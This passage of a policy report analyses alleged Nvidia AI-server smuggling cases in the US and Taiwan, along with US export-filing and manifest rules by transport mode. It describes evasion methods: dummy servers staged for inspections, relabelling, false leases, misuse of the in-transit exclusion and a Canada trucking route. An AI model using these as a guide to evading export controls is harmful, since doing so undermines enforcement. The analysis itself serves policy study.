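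Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which it gives a figure. The full amount is presumably larger, because prosecutors say the scheme as a whole sent "massive quantities" there. They do not claim that every server Company-1 bought ended up in China, though news reports often treat the $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled.

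Even $510 million worth of servers could have travelled by any mode. At about $281,000 each, the price in one Earthmade order, that sum would buy roughly 1,800 servers. If each weighed about 130 kg, Nvidia's figure for its DGX H100, the total would be about 235 tonnes. That would fill a large cargo aircraft two or three times, or about a dozen 20-foot containers. Newer servers cost and weigh more, so the real numbers would differ, but the quantity would not be unusual for an airline or a shipping line.

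The servers had to cross the Pacific and then leave Taiwan, so they must have gone by air or sea on both legs. They could have gone by road only on the last stretch into China, and only if Company-1 kept them on the Asian mainland. American customs officers had no access to that stretch. At the American end, officers would have seen Super Micro, a well-known manufacturer, sending its own products to its own site in Taiwan, and if they had opened the boxes, they would have found genuine servers.

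#### The holds, the audits and the dummy servers

Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account based on the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of managing the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

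When Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025, the real servers had allegedly already gone to China. Prosecutors say the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

Some of the same dummies reappeared in December, when the US Commerce Department came for an end-use check, an official visit to confirm that exported goods are at their declared location. Security cameras allegedly filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers before the visit. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors also say that Sun posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm while answering the inspectors' questions.

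Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, covering conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The March indictment had charged him with only the first three. EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to 12 November 2026. But when Tom's Hardware reported the plea, Liaw's trial was still due to start on 2 November, so Sun probably entered it in October.

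EconoTimes reports that the agreement requires Sun to give information and testify if prosecutors ask, and the court plans to sentence him on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and has not appeared in court. A trial or Sun's testimony might reveal how the servers got from Southeast Asia to China.

### Fooling an inspector as a form of displacement

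According to the published allegations, the defendants kept the same customer and route after the compliance team started holding shipments, but changed the documents and the contents of a warehouse. The allegations do not include any attempt to find another buyer, transit country or server maker.

The false leases count as displacement under a broad definition, because they changed the declared paperwork, which is part of a channel. The dummy servers fit less well, because they changed what an inspector would find after the goods had gone. But successful deception has the same effect as full displacement, because the chips still reach China despite the check.

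The displacement ratio would also miss deception. If smugglers fool inspectors, traffic on the policed channel does not fall, so calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero. Customs statistics would show an unchanged flow of legal-looking exports to Southeast Asia, and a researcher who looked only for shifts between airports and seaports would find no change.

The cost model from the previous section should include a third option. Besides switching channels or quitting, a smuggler can pay to bring the risk on his usual channel back down. The cost of the dummies is unknown, but at an assumed $5,000 each, 2,107 of them would cost about $10.5 million, or 2% of the value of the servers allegedly diverted in those few weeks of 2025. The defendants also allegedly used them more than once. Because the dummies have a large fixed cost and a small cost per inspection, they suit big operations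 best, just as the duty-free zones suited the largest Philippine importers.

The defendants may also have kept the same route because Super Micro had to approve each allocation of servers, and Company-1 was already an established customer whose executives were willing to take part. A new front company would have had to explain to the same compliance team why it wanted hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI hardware. This is an inference from the allegations, and the prosecutors do not discuss why the defendants kept the route.

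But deception creates risks that a change of carrier does not. Staging a warehouse takes helpers, replicas and false statements to federal officials, and in this case it allegedly left video evidence too, whereas shipping by sea instead of air leaves only an ordinary booking. Sun's extra conviction for conspiring to obstruct justice shows that a check can help prosecutors even when the goods have already gone.

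It is less clear how well the deception worked. Prosecutors say only that the defendants tried to pass the December inspection, and unsealed the indictment three months later. An end-use check comes too late to stop the shipment it concerns, so passing one helps a smuggler with later orders. The dummies helped the smugglers a great deal if Company-1 kept receiving servers for months after the August audit, but the published figures do not break its purchases down by month.

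### Operation Gatekeeper

The Houston case comes closest to a before-and-after test, because one shipment was stopped on a known date while the buying continued. Alan Hsu owned Hao Global, a Texas company that had been inactive for a decade when he began buying AI chips through it in October 2024. He and the company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They admitted smuggling in a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

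Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reconstructs the timeline from court documents. On 12 November 2024 Hsu travelled to North Carolina to inspect chips at his supplier, then sent paperwork describing them as "Computer Servers". The chips left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong. Commerce Department agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta on 24 February 2025, but Hsu kept buying, or trying to buy, until May.

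None of the published accounts mentions a new route, carrier or description after the Atlanta stop. Hsu used both Singapore and Malaysia, according to these accounts, but they do not date the Malaysian shipments, so he may have added Malaysia in response to the stop or used both from the start. Atlanta is inland and has a major cargo airport, which suggests air freight. But the chips could also have been on a truck to a seaport, so the table leaves the mode blank.

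The stop was probably too small to force a change. At $35,000 each, the 32 chips were worth about $1.1 million, while prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. Losing only those 32 would have added roughly 2% to the cost of the chips delivered. Agents seized more goods during the wider investigation, but it is unclear from the reports how much belonged to Hsu or when he learned of the seizures.

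#### What the government stopped

US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei said that the authorities had kept about $100 million worth of chips from going overseas, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Covering Katy News reports that Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips but paid only $53 million. The unpaid remainder, $107.8 million, is close to Ganjei's figure, so his figure may include chips that Hsu never paid for and may not be a clear measure of smuggling prevented.

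Much of the $100 million may therefore be orders that Hsu never completed rather than chips that agents seized. A buyer in China who has paid for a seized server has lost money, but one whose order falls through can spend the same money with another smuggler. Hsu's funding came from companies and individuals with ties to China, and the case does not show what they did next. The $100 million is a fair estimate of what this network failed to deliver, but it could greatly overstate the reduction in China's total supply.

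#### Relabelled chips and a disputed court ruling

The same investigation led to charges against Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Chinese IT firm. The Justice Department alleges that Gong's associates obtained chips through straw purchasers, who hide the real buyer. Workers then replaced the Nvidia labels with the name of a nonexistent company, SANDKYAN. The export papers allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts. An undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million in equipment the next day.

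There is no public evidence that the relabelling was a reaction to the stop in Atlanta eleven weeks earlier, or that it began after February 2025. Prosecutors say that Gong and Yuan conspired independently of Hsu, and the Justice Department (2025) dates the conspiracy alleged in its complaint against Gong from November 2023.

The allegations do include one reaction to enforcement. After the authorities detained some chips and other equipment, Yuan allegedly directed discussions about a story his company could tell to get them back. As in the Super Micro case, the alleged response was to mislead officials about goods on an existing channel. The owner of a detained shipment has a reason to do this, because the goods may still be recoverable.

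Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. The government announced the case on the same day that President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which gave the defence an unusual argument. Lawyers for one of the men asked for records of the White House deliberations, and the judge indicated that he might dismiss the case if the government did not produce them, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*. In June 2026 he instead ruled that prosecutors had met their obligations without the records, and he delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

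This dispute may explain a claim by EconoTimes that one of the five prosecutions includes a "decision excluding key evidence". The article does not name the case, and other coverage of the five does not mention such a decision. The Houston ruling concerned which government records the defence could see, not whether evidence could be used at trial. Until someone identifies the decision, the claim is too weak to count against any of the prosecutions.

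### Los Angeles and Tampa

The oldest of the alleged schemes involved ALX Solutions, a company near Los Angeles run by Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang. It was founded shortly after the Commerce Department started to require licences in October 2022. In the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, prosecutors allege that the company sent at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The last one mentioned, in December 2024, allegedly carried controlled chips under a false label.

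ALX received no money from the companies to which it was supposedly exporting, but it did receive money from Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Investigators can compare payments with export papers without opening a box, and this works equally well for air and sea freight.

Agents seized the defendants' phones and found messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade American law, which suggests that the defendants chose the route deliberately. The Justice Department does not say that they had previously lost goods on another route, so the case is not evidence of displacement.

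In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The sentence is probably from the ALX case, since the same US Attorney's office prosecuted ALX and the offence is similar, but the report's summary does not identify the defendant as Geng or Yang.

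The second Los Angeles case is much larger. Prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers* dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024. Lui allegedly gave manufacturers false documents that named users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight forwarders send the servers on to China.

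Lui's company ordered 27 servers with H100 chips from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). A packing list recorded their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China.

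The price comes to about $281,000 a server, or $35,000 a chip if each server held eight chips. At 130 kg apiece, the 27 servers would weigh 3.5 tonnes, which a cargo plane or a single shipping container could easily carry. Kuala Lumpur has a large airport and a major seaport nearby, so the destination is also consistent with shipment by either air or sea.

Earthmade's payments would have looked less suspicious than ALX's. In 2024 Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipment companies based in Malaysia, where many of the servers were supposed to go. Comparing the payer's country with the declared destination can therefore flag ALX's payments but miss Earthmade's. The published accounts mention no seizure or hold during the alleged scheme, so they give no event after which to look for a switch between air, sea and land transport.

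Of the five prosecutions, the Tampa case has the least public information. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that prosecutors charged four people who allegedly used a company, Janford Realtor, to export hundreds of Nvidia chips and ten HP supercomputers. Despite its name, Janford had not completed any property deals, according to EconoTimes. One of the accused, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied chips and received $2 million from the company.

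Maruccia also reports that at least 50 H200 chips reached China, but this is unconfirmed, and he may have mistaken attempted shipments for completed ones. His article mentions no transit country, seizure date or later change of method. It therefore adds an example of a front company but no evidence about displacement.

### Several routes at once

Singapore and Malaysia both appear in the Hsu, ALX and Earthmade cases, which span late 2022 to 2025. The published accounts do not establish that smugglers moved from one country to the other as enforcement tightened. Showing such displacement would require at least three dated facts, and none of the accounts includes all of them: shipments through one country, a check that made that country riskier, and a later shift towards the other.

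Smugglers could have simpler reasons to use both countries. Different forwarders may serve different customers, and a group that divides its shipments loses less if one forwarder is caught. Shipping these chips to either country required no licence at the time, provided the buyer had no Chinese parent, so a smuggler had no strong legal reason to prefer one. Using both still makes later displacement cheaper, because a group that already has a forwarder in each country can move its next shipment without the setup cost that might otherwise keep it on a riskier route.

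The cases also differ in what a cargo search could have found. Hsu, ALX and Gong allegedly misdescribed the goods, so an officer who opened the box and knew what an AI chip looks like could have noticed. In the Super Micro and Earthmade cases, the main lie was about the buyer. More searches at American airports might catch some of the misdescribed shipments, but would do little to stop correctly described servers going to a plausible customer in Malaysia.

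If smugglers responded to more searches by setting up customers who looked plausible on paper, counts of air and sea shipments would not reveal this displacement. The five cases show that both methods exist, but not that anyone switched from one to the other after a search.

Five prosecutions are also a poor sample for estimating how often smugglers switch between air, sea and land. A group that lost a shipment at an airport, moved to sea freight and was never caught would not appear in court. The lack of a documented switch in these cases is therefore weak evidence that switching is rare, but it does mean the cases cannot be cited as proof that switching is common.

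The ALX case might still allow a proper test. American export filings normally include the mode of transport, and investigators reviewed the company's export records for at least 21 shipments. Those records should show which shipments went by air, which went by sea, and in what order. If investigators also know when officers held or examined any of them, they could check whether the next shipment went a different way.

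## The Apex Logistics inquiry and US export checks by transport mode

Freight forwarders, the companies that book transport and prepare export papers for shippers, handled goods in several of the five prosecutions, but prosecutors have not charged any of them. BIS is investigating a forwarder, Apex Logistics of Singapore, over Nvidia-powered servers that may have ended up in China. Bloomberg reported the inquiry on 27 August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Singapore-based Apex Logistics ‘fully cooperating’ in US probe into alleged smuggling*. The inquiry could lead to the first action against a transport company over chip smuggling. It also covers a leg that began in the United States, where American officers could have opened the boxes.

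### The 47 shipments

Business Standard's *US probes Singapore-based Apex Logistics over alleged Nvidia chip smuggling* cites an unnamed person familiar with Apex's response, who said that BIS is examining 47 shipments the company handled in 2024. The person said that two Apex employees had labelled each shipment with a code indicating that the hardware was not subject to US export controls. BIS first contacted Apex in late 2024 and again in early 2025. Both employees left shortly after the company heard about the investigation.

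BIS did not respond to a request for comment, so the number of shipments and the explanation about the code come from someone close to Apex's side. Blaming two people who have left is convenient for the company, but the claim may still be true.

The suspected route ran from Taiwan to the United States, then to an Asian country outside China, then to Hong Kong, where drivers took the servers into the mainland. BIS is concentrating on the leg from the United States to Southeast Asia. The transport mode is known only for the last leg. The servers must have crossed the Pacific by air or sea, and Apex handles both. Its website describes it as China's top air freight forwarder in 2025, which makes air plausible but not certain.

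The servers' route through the United States is odd, because a direct flight from Taiwan to Southeast Asia takes only a few hours. The detour also brought the goods within reach of American officers, which a smuggler would normally want to avoid. Neither news account explains it. Apex works for the customers who buy servers, so the buyer may have been an American company.

The number of servers is also unknown. In other smuggling cases, prosecutors have described single shipments of 50 to 60 servers. If the 47 shipments were that large, they held roughly 2,350 to 2,820 servers, worth about $660 million to $790 million at the price Earthmade paid. But a shipment can be a single crate, and Apex says only that "a small number of shipments" may have gone on to prohibited places.

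Apex says it is cooperating fully and is committed to complying with the rules. The person familiar with its response says it has tightened its compliance procedures since the investigation began. Its Swiss owner, Kuehne+Nagel, calls the case an "isolated matter within a wider US government investigation" and says the authorities have not contacted it. Kuehne+Nagel bought a majority of Apex in May 2021 and the rest in October 2025, so it already controlled the company when the 47 shipments moved.

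### From the export filing to the loading dock

The US Foreign Trade Regulations require exporters to file electronically for goods worth more than $2,500 per product code, or regardless of value if the shipment needs a BIS licence. Smugglers gain little by splitting an order into small parcels, as importers did in the Philippines, because even one H100 costs about 14 times the threshold.

The American seller or its agent enters the shipment's details in the government's Automated Export System. If the foreign buyer arranges the transport, it appoints an American agent, often a forwarder, to file them. The system sends back warnings about missing, conflicting or unlikely entries, and a transaction number once it accepts the filing. The airline or shipping line may not load the crates until its papers show either that number or a citation explaining why the shipment needs no filing.

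US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) can then look for suspicious shipments using its risk-scoring software, the Automated Targeting System. Officers may ask for more documents, hold the crates or open them. If the papers describe the servers correctly and name a plausible Malaysian buyer, opening a crate will only confirm that it contains servers.

CBP can also check the exporter's account against the cargo manifest, the carrier's list of what is on board. The table gives the export filing deadlines from the Foreign Trade Regulations and the state of the manifest rules. The last column is inferred from the deadlines and does not describe measured practice.

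| Mode | Export filing due | Cargo manifest | What the filing deadline leaves time for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel | 24 hours before loading | Usually due within four business days after clearance to sail; CBP has proposed an earlier deadline | Requesting documents and opening a container before loading |
| Air, including couriers | 2 hours before scheduled departure | Voluntary electronic test | A quick review; a search only if officers are close by |
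| Truck | 1 hour before reaching the border | Pilot still at the planning stage in December 2023 | Picking out a truck to search when it arrives |
| Rail | 2 hours before reaching the border | Electronic filing 24 hours before departure, with enforcement from October 2027 | Flagging a wagon, though a search may delay the train |
| Mail | 2 hours before export | Outside these manifest programmes | Setting a parcel aside |

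These are the latest permitted times, and many exporters file earlier. Some sellers with a good record can file up to five days after the goods leave. That privilege does not normally cover goods that need a BIS licence, and it never covers shipments arranged by a foreign buyer. A new shell company would also struggle to get it, because the Census Bureau can refuse applicants with no filing history. A smuggler would need to work through an established exporter to file late.

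#### What the Apex code could have switched off

Neither news account includes the code that the two Apex employees allegedly used. One possibility is the exclusion for goods in transit. Goods that pass through the United States from one foreign country to another need no export filing, as long as they do not enter the country for consumption or warehousing. A shipper could make servers going from Taiwan to Southeast Asia appear to qualify.

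The exclusion covers only the filing, so export controls still apply to the hardware. But it would have removed the main record that CBP uses before departure, and the filing deadlines in the table would not have applied.

Alternatively, the employees may have made the usual filing and entered a code indicating that the servers needed no licence. CBP would then have had the buyer's name, the value and the destination in advance, but nothing to prompt a licence check. The filings would also have left 47 entries in a government database, which might help explain how BIS came to focus on a specific set of shipments. The two possibilities call for different remedies, because officials would need a second record to detect a false exclusion but could detect a false licence code from the existing record if they could tell that the classification was wrong.

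#### Manifests by sea, air and land

The manifest may be the only electronic record that CBP receives for cargo without an export filing. Sea manifests usually arrive too late for CBP to stop the loading. Shipping lines generally have four business days after clearance to submit the complete manifest, and approved carriers that file electronically have up to ten calendar days after departure.

CBP's *Electronic Export Manifest for Vessel Cargo* (2026), a proposed rule from February, would require eight pieces of information at least 24 hours before loading and most of the rest two hours before the ship leaves. CBP could then run its targeting software on all sea exports and hold suspicious containers on the dock. CBP estimates that the rule would cost about $13.7 million a year and save about $15.5 million, not counting what companies would save on paper, printing and storage. The cost estimate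 excludes the time officers would spend on any additional examinations, and officers would still have to open a container to check what is inside.

In May, CBP (2026) also renewed its voluntary test of vessel manifests for two years. The test has run since 2015 without becoming a general requirement for carriers.

Late manifests hinder enforcement less at sea than by air. A server on a cargo plane may be in a Malaysian warehouse the next day, but a ship from Los Angeles takes weeks to reach Malaysia, so a manifest filed four business days after clearance still arrives while the container is crossing the Pacific. BIS can then order the carrier to return the cargo or ask officials at the destination to meet the ship.

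Air manifests are also still voluntary. CBP (2026) extends the air manifest test for two years from 6 May. Participants file at least four hours before loading, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *ACE Export Manifest for Air Cargo Test Renewed*. That is usefully earlier than the exporter's deadline of two hours before departure, but a forwarder who wants to hide something can choose an airline outside the test.

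CBP has made advance electronic manifests compulsory first for rail, the mode least useful for getting chips from the United States to China. The rule covers exports to Canada and Mexico, according to KPMG's *U.S. CBP finalizes ACE electronic export manifest requirements for rail cargo* (2026). It takes effect on 26 October 2026, and CBP will begin enforcing it a year later. When it proposed the rule, CBP said the lack of rail data hampered its enforcement of export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Electronic Submission of Rail Export Manifest Data Proposed by CBP*. For trucks, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Manifest Pilots for Ship and Air Cargo Extended* mentions only a pilot that CBP was planning at the end of 2023.

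Exporters generally do not have to make an export filing for shipments to Canada. A smuggler could also avoid this filing by declaring Canada as the final destination, trucking servers across the border and flying them to Asia from there. The published accounts of the five prosecutions do not mention this method, but it would change the transport mode, route and paperwork at once.

### What forwarders and carriers have to check

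An agent must prepare an export filing accurately and on time, using information from the seller and others involved. The Foreign Trade Regulations give the agent some protection if it can show that it reasonably relied on what other responsible parties told it. A carrier has the narrower duty of making sure, before it loads the cargo, that the transport papers carry a filing number or an exemption citation. These regulations do not require it to open the crate to check whether the citation is true.

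The person familiar with Apex's response says the company cannot give a full count of the restricted servers it moved because it relied on codes and designations from its customers and the two former employees. That defence is reasonable for the customers if nothing looked wrong, but much weaker for the employees, since American law generally holds a company responsible for what its staff do in the course of their work. If BIS can show that the two employees knew the codes were false, Apex's best argument may be that it cooperated and changed its procedures afterwards.

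The export control rules separately forbid anyone to transport or forward controlled goods knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Penalties vary widely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 describes a man who received six months of home confinement, two years' probation and a $4,000 fine for submitting a false export filing to help smuggle stolen vehicles. The defendants in the Super Micro case face up to 20 years in prison.

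BIS penalties, civil and criminal combined, rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Its best-known recent settlements were not with freight companies but with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and Cadence, which makes design software. In May 2025, after the 47 shipments had gone, BIS issued guidance on preventing the diversion of AI chips.

A penalty against Apex could do more to limit displacement than extra searches at one airport. A forwarder often books both air and sea freight for the same customer, so better checks by the forwarder raise the smuggler's risk on both. However, the smuggler can switch to a less careful forwarder. Whether he does depends on how many forwarders will accept large consignments of servers without asking questions, which BIS could not learn from a single fine.

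### How much cargo officers can inspect

CBP does not appear to publish the share of exports it physically inspects by air, sea, truck, rail or mail. BIS reports 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal 2025, or about two detentions a day nationwide, but does not break them down by mode. These figures cover all the goods that BIS controls, from firearms to aircraft parts. Without the number of shipments examined or the amount smuggled, they can't be used to estimate a smuggler's chance of being caught on any mode.

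The closest evidence on checks by transport mode covers people leaving the United States by land. An audit by the Homeland Security Department's inspector general found that officers at many locations on the southwestern and northern borders carried out no outbound inspections, which are not mandatory, according to the trade publication HSToday. Officers who did inspect departing travelers seized $58 million in currency and 2,306 firearms in the five fiscal years to 2022. The audit did not measure searches of commercial freight, so it offers only limited evidence about whether a truckload of servers would be inspected.

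The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found staffing problems at both CBP and BIS. In 2017, GAO reported that CBP had generally missed the minimum staffing set by Congress for four of nine types of position, and CBP officials said that shortages could reduce cargo inspections. That review is old and covered imports. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS's enforcement branch had grown from 171 positions in fiscal 2013 to 247 in fiscal 2024. However, about 9% of the bureau's positions were vacant at the end of that period, and BIS had not done bureau-wide workforce planning since 2016.

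Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, and more than their counterparts at similar agencies. He was asking for money, which gave him a reason to emphasize their workload, but GAO's findings on workload and staffing support his main point.

| BIS enforcement | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
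|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed overseas | 25 | 65 |

The law firm Torres Trade Law puts the enforcement request lower, at about $255 million out of $450 million for the whole bureau. Congress decides the final amount. Neither set of figures shows how many of the new staff would work on air or sea cargo.

The overseas posts could have the broadest effect, because an official who visits a buyer in Malaysia can check on servers that arrived by air, sea or land. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped. Even a visit to the right warehouse can fail if the servers there are replicas, as in the Super Micro case.

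BIS also has trouble choosing what to check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) concluded that BIS needed a stronger end-use check process to identify and prevent restricted shipments to Russia and Belarus. Salehi's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026) reports that a separate audit by the same office found that BIS did not consistently verify where controlled exports to China ended up. The papers for smuggled chips usually list another country, so BIS would have to distinguish them from legal trade with Malaysia or Thailand before it could send anyone to check.

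### Whether the deadlines push smugglers between air and sea

Filing deadlines give CBP at least a day to consider a sea shipment before loading, but it may have only two hours for an air shipment. If the shorter window makes air shipments harder to stop, smugglers are likely to prefer sending goods by air.

Smugglers probably have reason to prefer air anyway. In the earlier made-up example of $500,000 worth of servers, freight and delay cost $5,000 by air and $22,000 by sea. The smuggler will choose sea only if the seizure rate by air is at least 3.4 percentage points higher than by sea. If the short deadline instead makes air safer, with seizure rates of 1% by air and 2% by sea, his expected cost is $10,000 by air and $32,000 by sea. The uneven deadlines strengthen a preference he already had, and changing them by a few hours would not change that preference.

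Compulsory vessel manifests matter more once officers start searching air cargo, because the cost of going by sea limits how much an airport crackdown can cost a smuggler. Suppose the seizure rate by air rises to 10% and the smuggler moves to sea. The crackdown would cost him $22,000 a shipment if the seizure rate by sea were 2%, but $32,000 if manifests had already raised that rate to 4%. This would be true even if every smuggled server had travelled by air until then.

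Nobody outside the government can say whether smuggled chips are more likely to be caught in air or sea cargo. The longer deadline for sea cargo gives officers at least 22 more hours, but this helps only if they use the time, and CBP might search so little sea cargo that a container is still safer for a smuggler than an air pallet. Inspection rates would answer the question only if they counted searches by officers who could recognise a controlled server.

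The evidence from smuggling cases points more towards changes in intermediaries and labels than in transport mode. In the Houston case, The Wire China reports that Alan Hsu turned to a Chinese-run warehouse network in the New York area after BIS agents detained his chips in Atlanta in February 2025. Workers there allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels. The Justice Department's announcement does not describe this switch. If the reported sequence is right, it is displacement in response to a particular check. But prosecutors date the alleged conspiracy behind the warehouses from November 2023, so the Atlanta stop may have sent Hsu to a relabelling operation that already existed. The Wire China's account does not show that he moved from air to sea.

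The Apex inquiry could provide a cleaner test. BIS contacted the company in late 2024, the two employees left soon afterwards, and Apex then tightened its procedures. BIS could look up the 2025 export filings of the customers behind the 47 shipments, which should show whether they stopped shipping, found another forwarder or changed modes. If the 2024 shipments used a false in-transit exclusion, BIS would also need the carriers' records, because the customers could falsely claim the exclusion again through their next forwarder and leave no filing.

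## Taiwan's Keelung case and its three routes to China

The published accounts of the American cases give too few dates to show whether smugglers changed routes after a check, but prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, have released the route of each batch and most of the shipment dates. On 24 August 2026 they charged nine people over 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The defendants had allegedly ordered the servers for a data centre in Taiwan. According to Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), 74 of the servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly and 8 through Japan and Hong Kong. Customs officers stopped the other 56 before they left for Japan.

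These are the prosecutors' allegations, and the reports do not mention a verdict.

### From a drug inquiry to nine indictments

The investigation began when coast guard officers working on a drug-smuggling case discovered that a man named Yu was using false papers to export AI servers, according to *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*, an article on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. Yu ran a customs-clearance company. On 20 May 2026 investigators searched 12 locations. The next day a court ordered the detention of Yu, a trader named Wang and the president of Flying Tiger Technology, the company that had bought the servers. Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) called the case Taiwan's first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling.

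A second round of searches on 29 June led to the detention of two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwanese branch and the head of Albatron, one of its distributors. After a third round on 24 July, the court also detained a manager at Nvidia's Taiwanese office, which brought the total to seven, according to TechNews' *內鬼抓到了！涉嫌走私輝達高階 AI 晶片至中國，輝達經理羈押禁見* (2026).

In August prosecutors charged those seven and a project manager at Chief Telecom, which rents out data-centre space. The ninth defendant allegedly issued false invoices to help move money out of Albatron. The man who controlled Flying Tiger is still at large, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026).

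### How Flying Tiger got the servers

To order 130 of these servers, a company in Taiwan had to be on Nvidia's list of approved buyers, name the end user and promise not to resell. An order of eight or more also required a visit to the site where the servers would run. 聯合新聞網's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告* gives the most detailed account of how the defendants allegedly got past these checks.

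Flying Tiger's two bosses began planning in February 2025 and brought in the insiders from July. One of the Super Micro managers explained the review process to them in advance. Albatron bought the servers on Flying Tiger's behalf and put up the money, so that Super Micro would not ask where Flying Tiger's funds came from. On 8 September Flying Tiger's president signed a statement that the company would use the servers itself in Taiwan and not export them to anyone under US sanctions.

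Staff from Nvidia and Super Micro inspected the Chief Telecom site two days later. Flying Tiger presented a price quotation as a lease, and the defendants hid that the space could not support 130 servers. Prosecutors say the Nvidia manager knew about the quotation and pushed for approval before the review was finished. Nvidia says it will work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro says its cooperation led to the arrest of its two former employees.

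The Keelung defendants staged a server room before the seller had agreed to the order, whereas the defendants in the New York case allegedly staged a warehouse after the servers had gone to China. An honest inspection in the Keelung case could therefore have kept the defendants from getting any of the servers. An inspector could also have tested the lie easily by comparing the electricity supply in the contract with the power the servers would need. Nvidia rates its own B300 server at about 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them would need nearly 2 megawatts.

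Buyers in China were evidently easy to find once the servers were in Taiwan. After the first two servers arrived, the original buyer could not pay, so the head of Albatron introduced a Chinese buyer instead. The trader, Wang, had another Chinese customer looking for servers. He asked a friend at Super Micro, who searched the company's internal system and found that Albatron had some, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴*.

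### What went where, and how

Super Micro first delivered two servers, then two batches of 64. The table uses the dates in the United Daily News accounts and labels the two Chinese customers A and B.

| Left Taiwan in 2026 | Servers | Route | Customer | Transport mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 16 | Directly to China | A | Not stated |
| 30 January | 26 | Through Indonesia | B | Not stated |
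| 2 and 12 February | 24 | Through Indonesia | A | Not stated |
| By 11 April | 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong | B | Probably sea as far as Hong Kong |
| Never left | 56 | Meant to go through Japan | A | Probably sea |

The two accounts disagree about one date. The first puts the last Indonesian shipment on 12 February and the second on 24 February, but the order of the routes is the same either way. The servers in the Japanese shipment left Japan for Hong Kong on 11 April. They must have left Taiwan earlier, but no sooner than March, when the last batch arrived from Super Micro.

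The evidence for sea transport comes from the prosecutors' first statement in May, before they had described the Indonesian route. According to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*, they said the suspects had shipped servers by sea from a port in northern Taiwan to Hong Kong. The suspects had also allegedly falsified the name of the goods and declared a country in Northeast Asia as the destination. That matches the route through Japan, where the servers did stop, though it was not their final destination.

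In May, prosecutors counted more than 10 servers on this route, but the indictment lists only 8. The later number is more reliable because the 8 servers sent and the 56 stopped add up to the 64 in the delivery records for the last batch.

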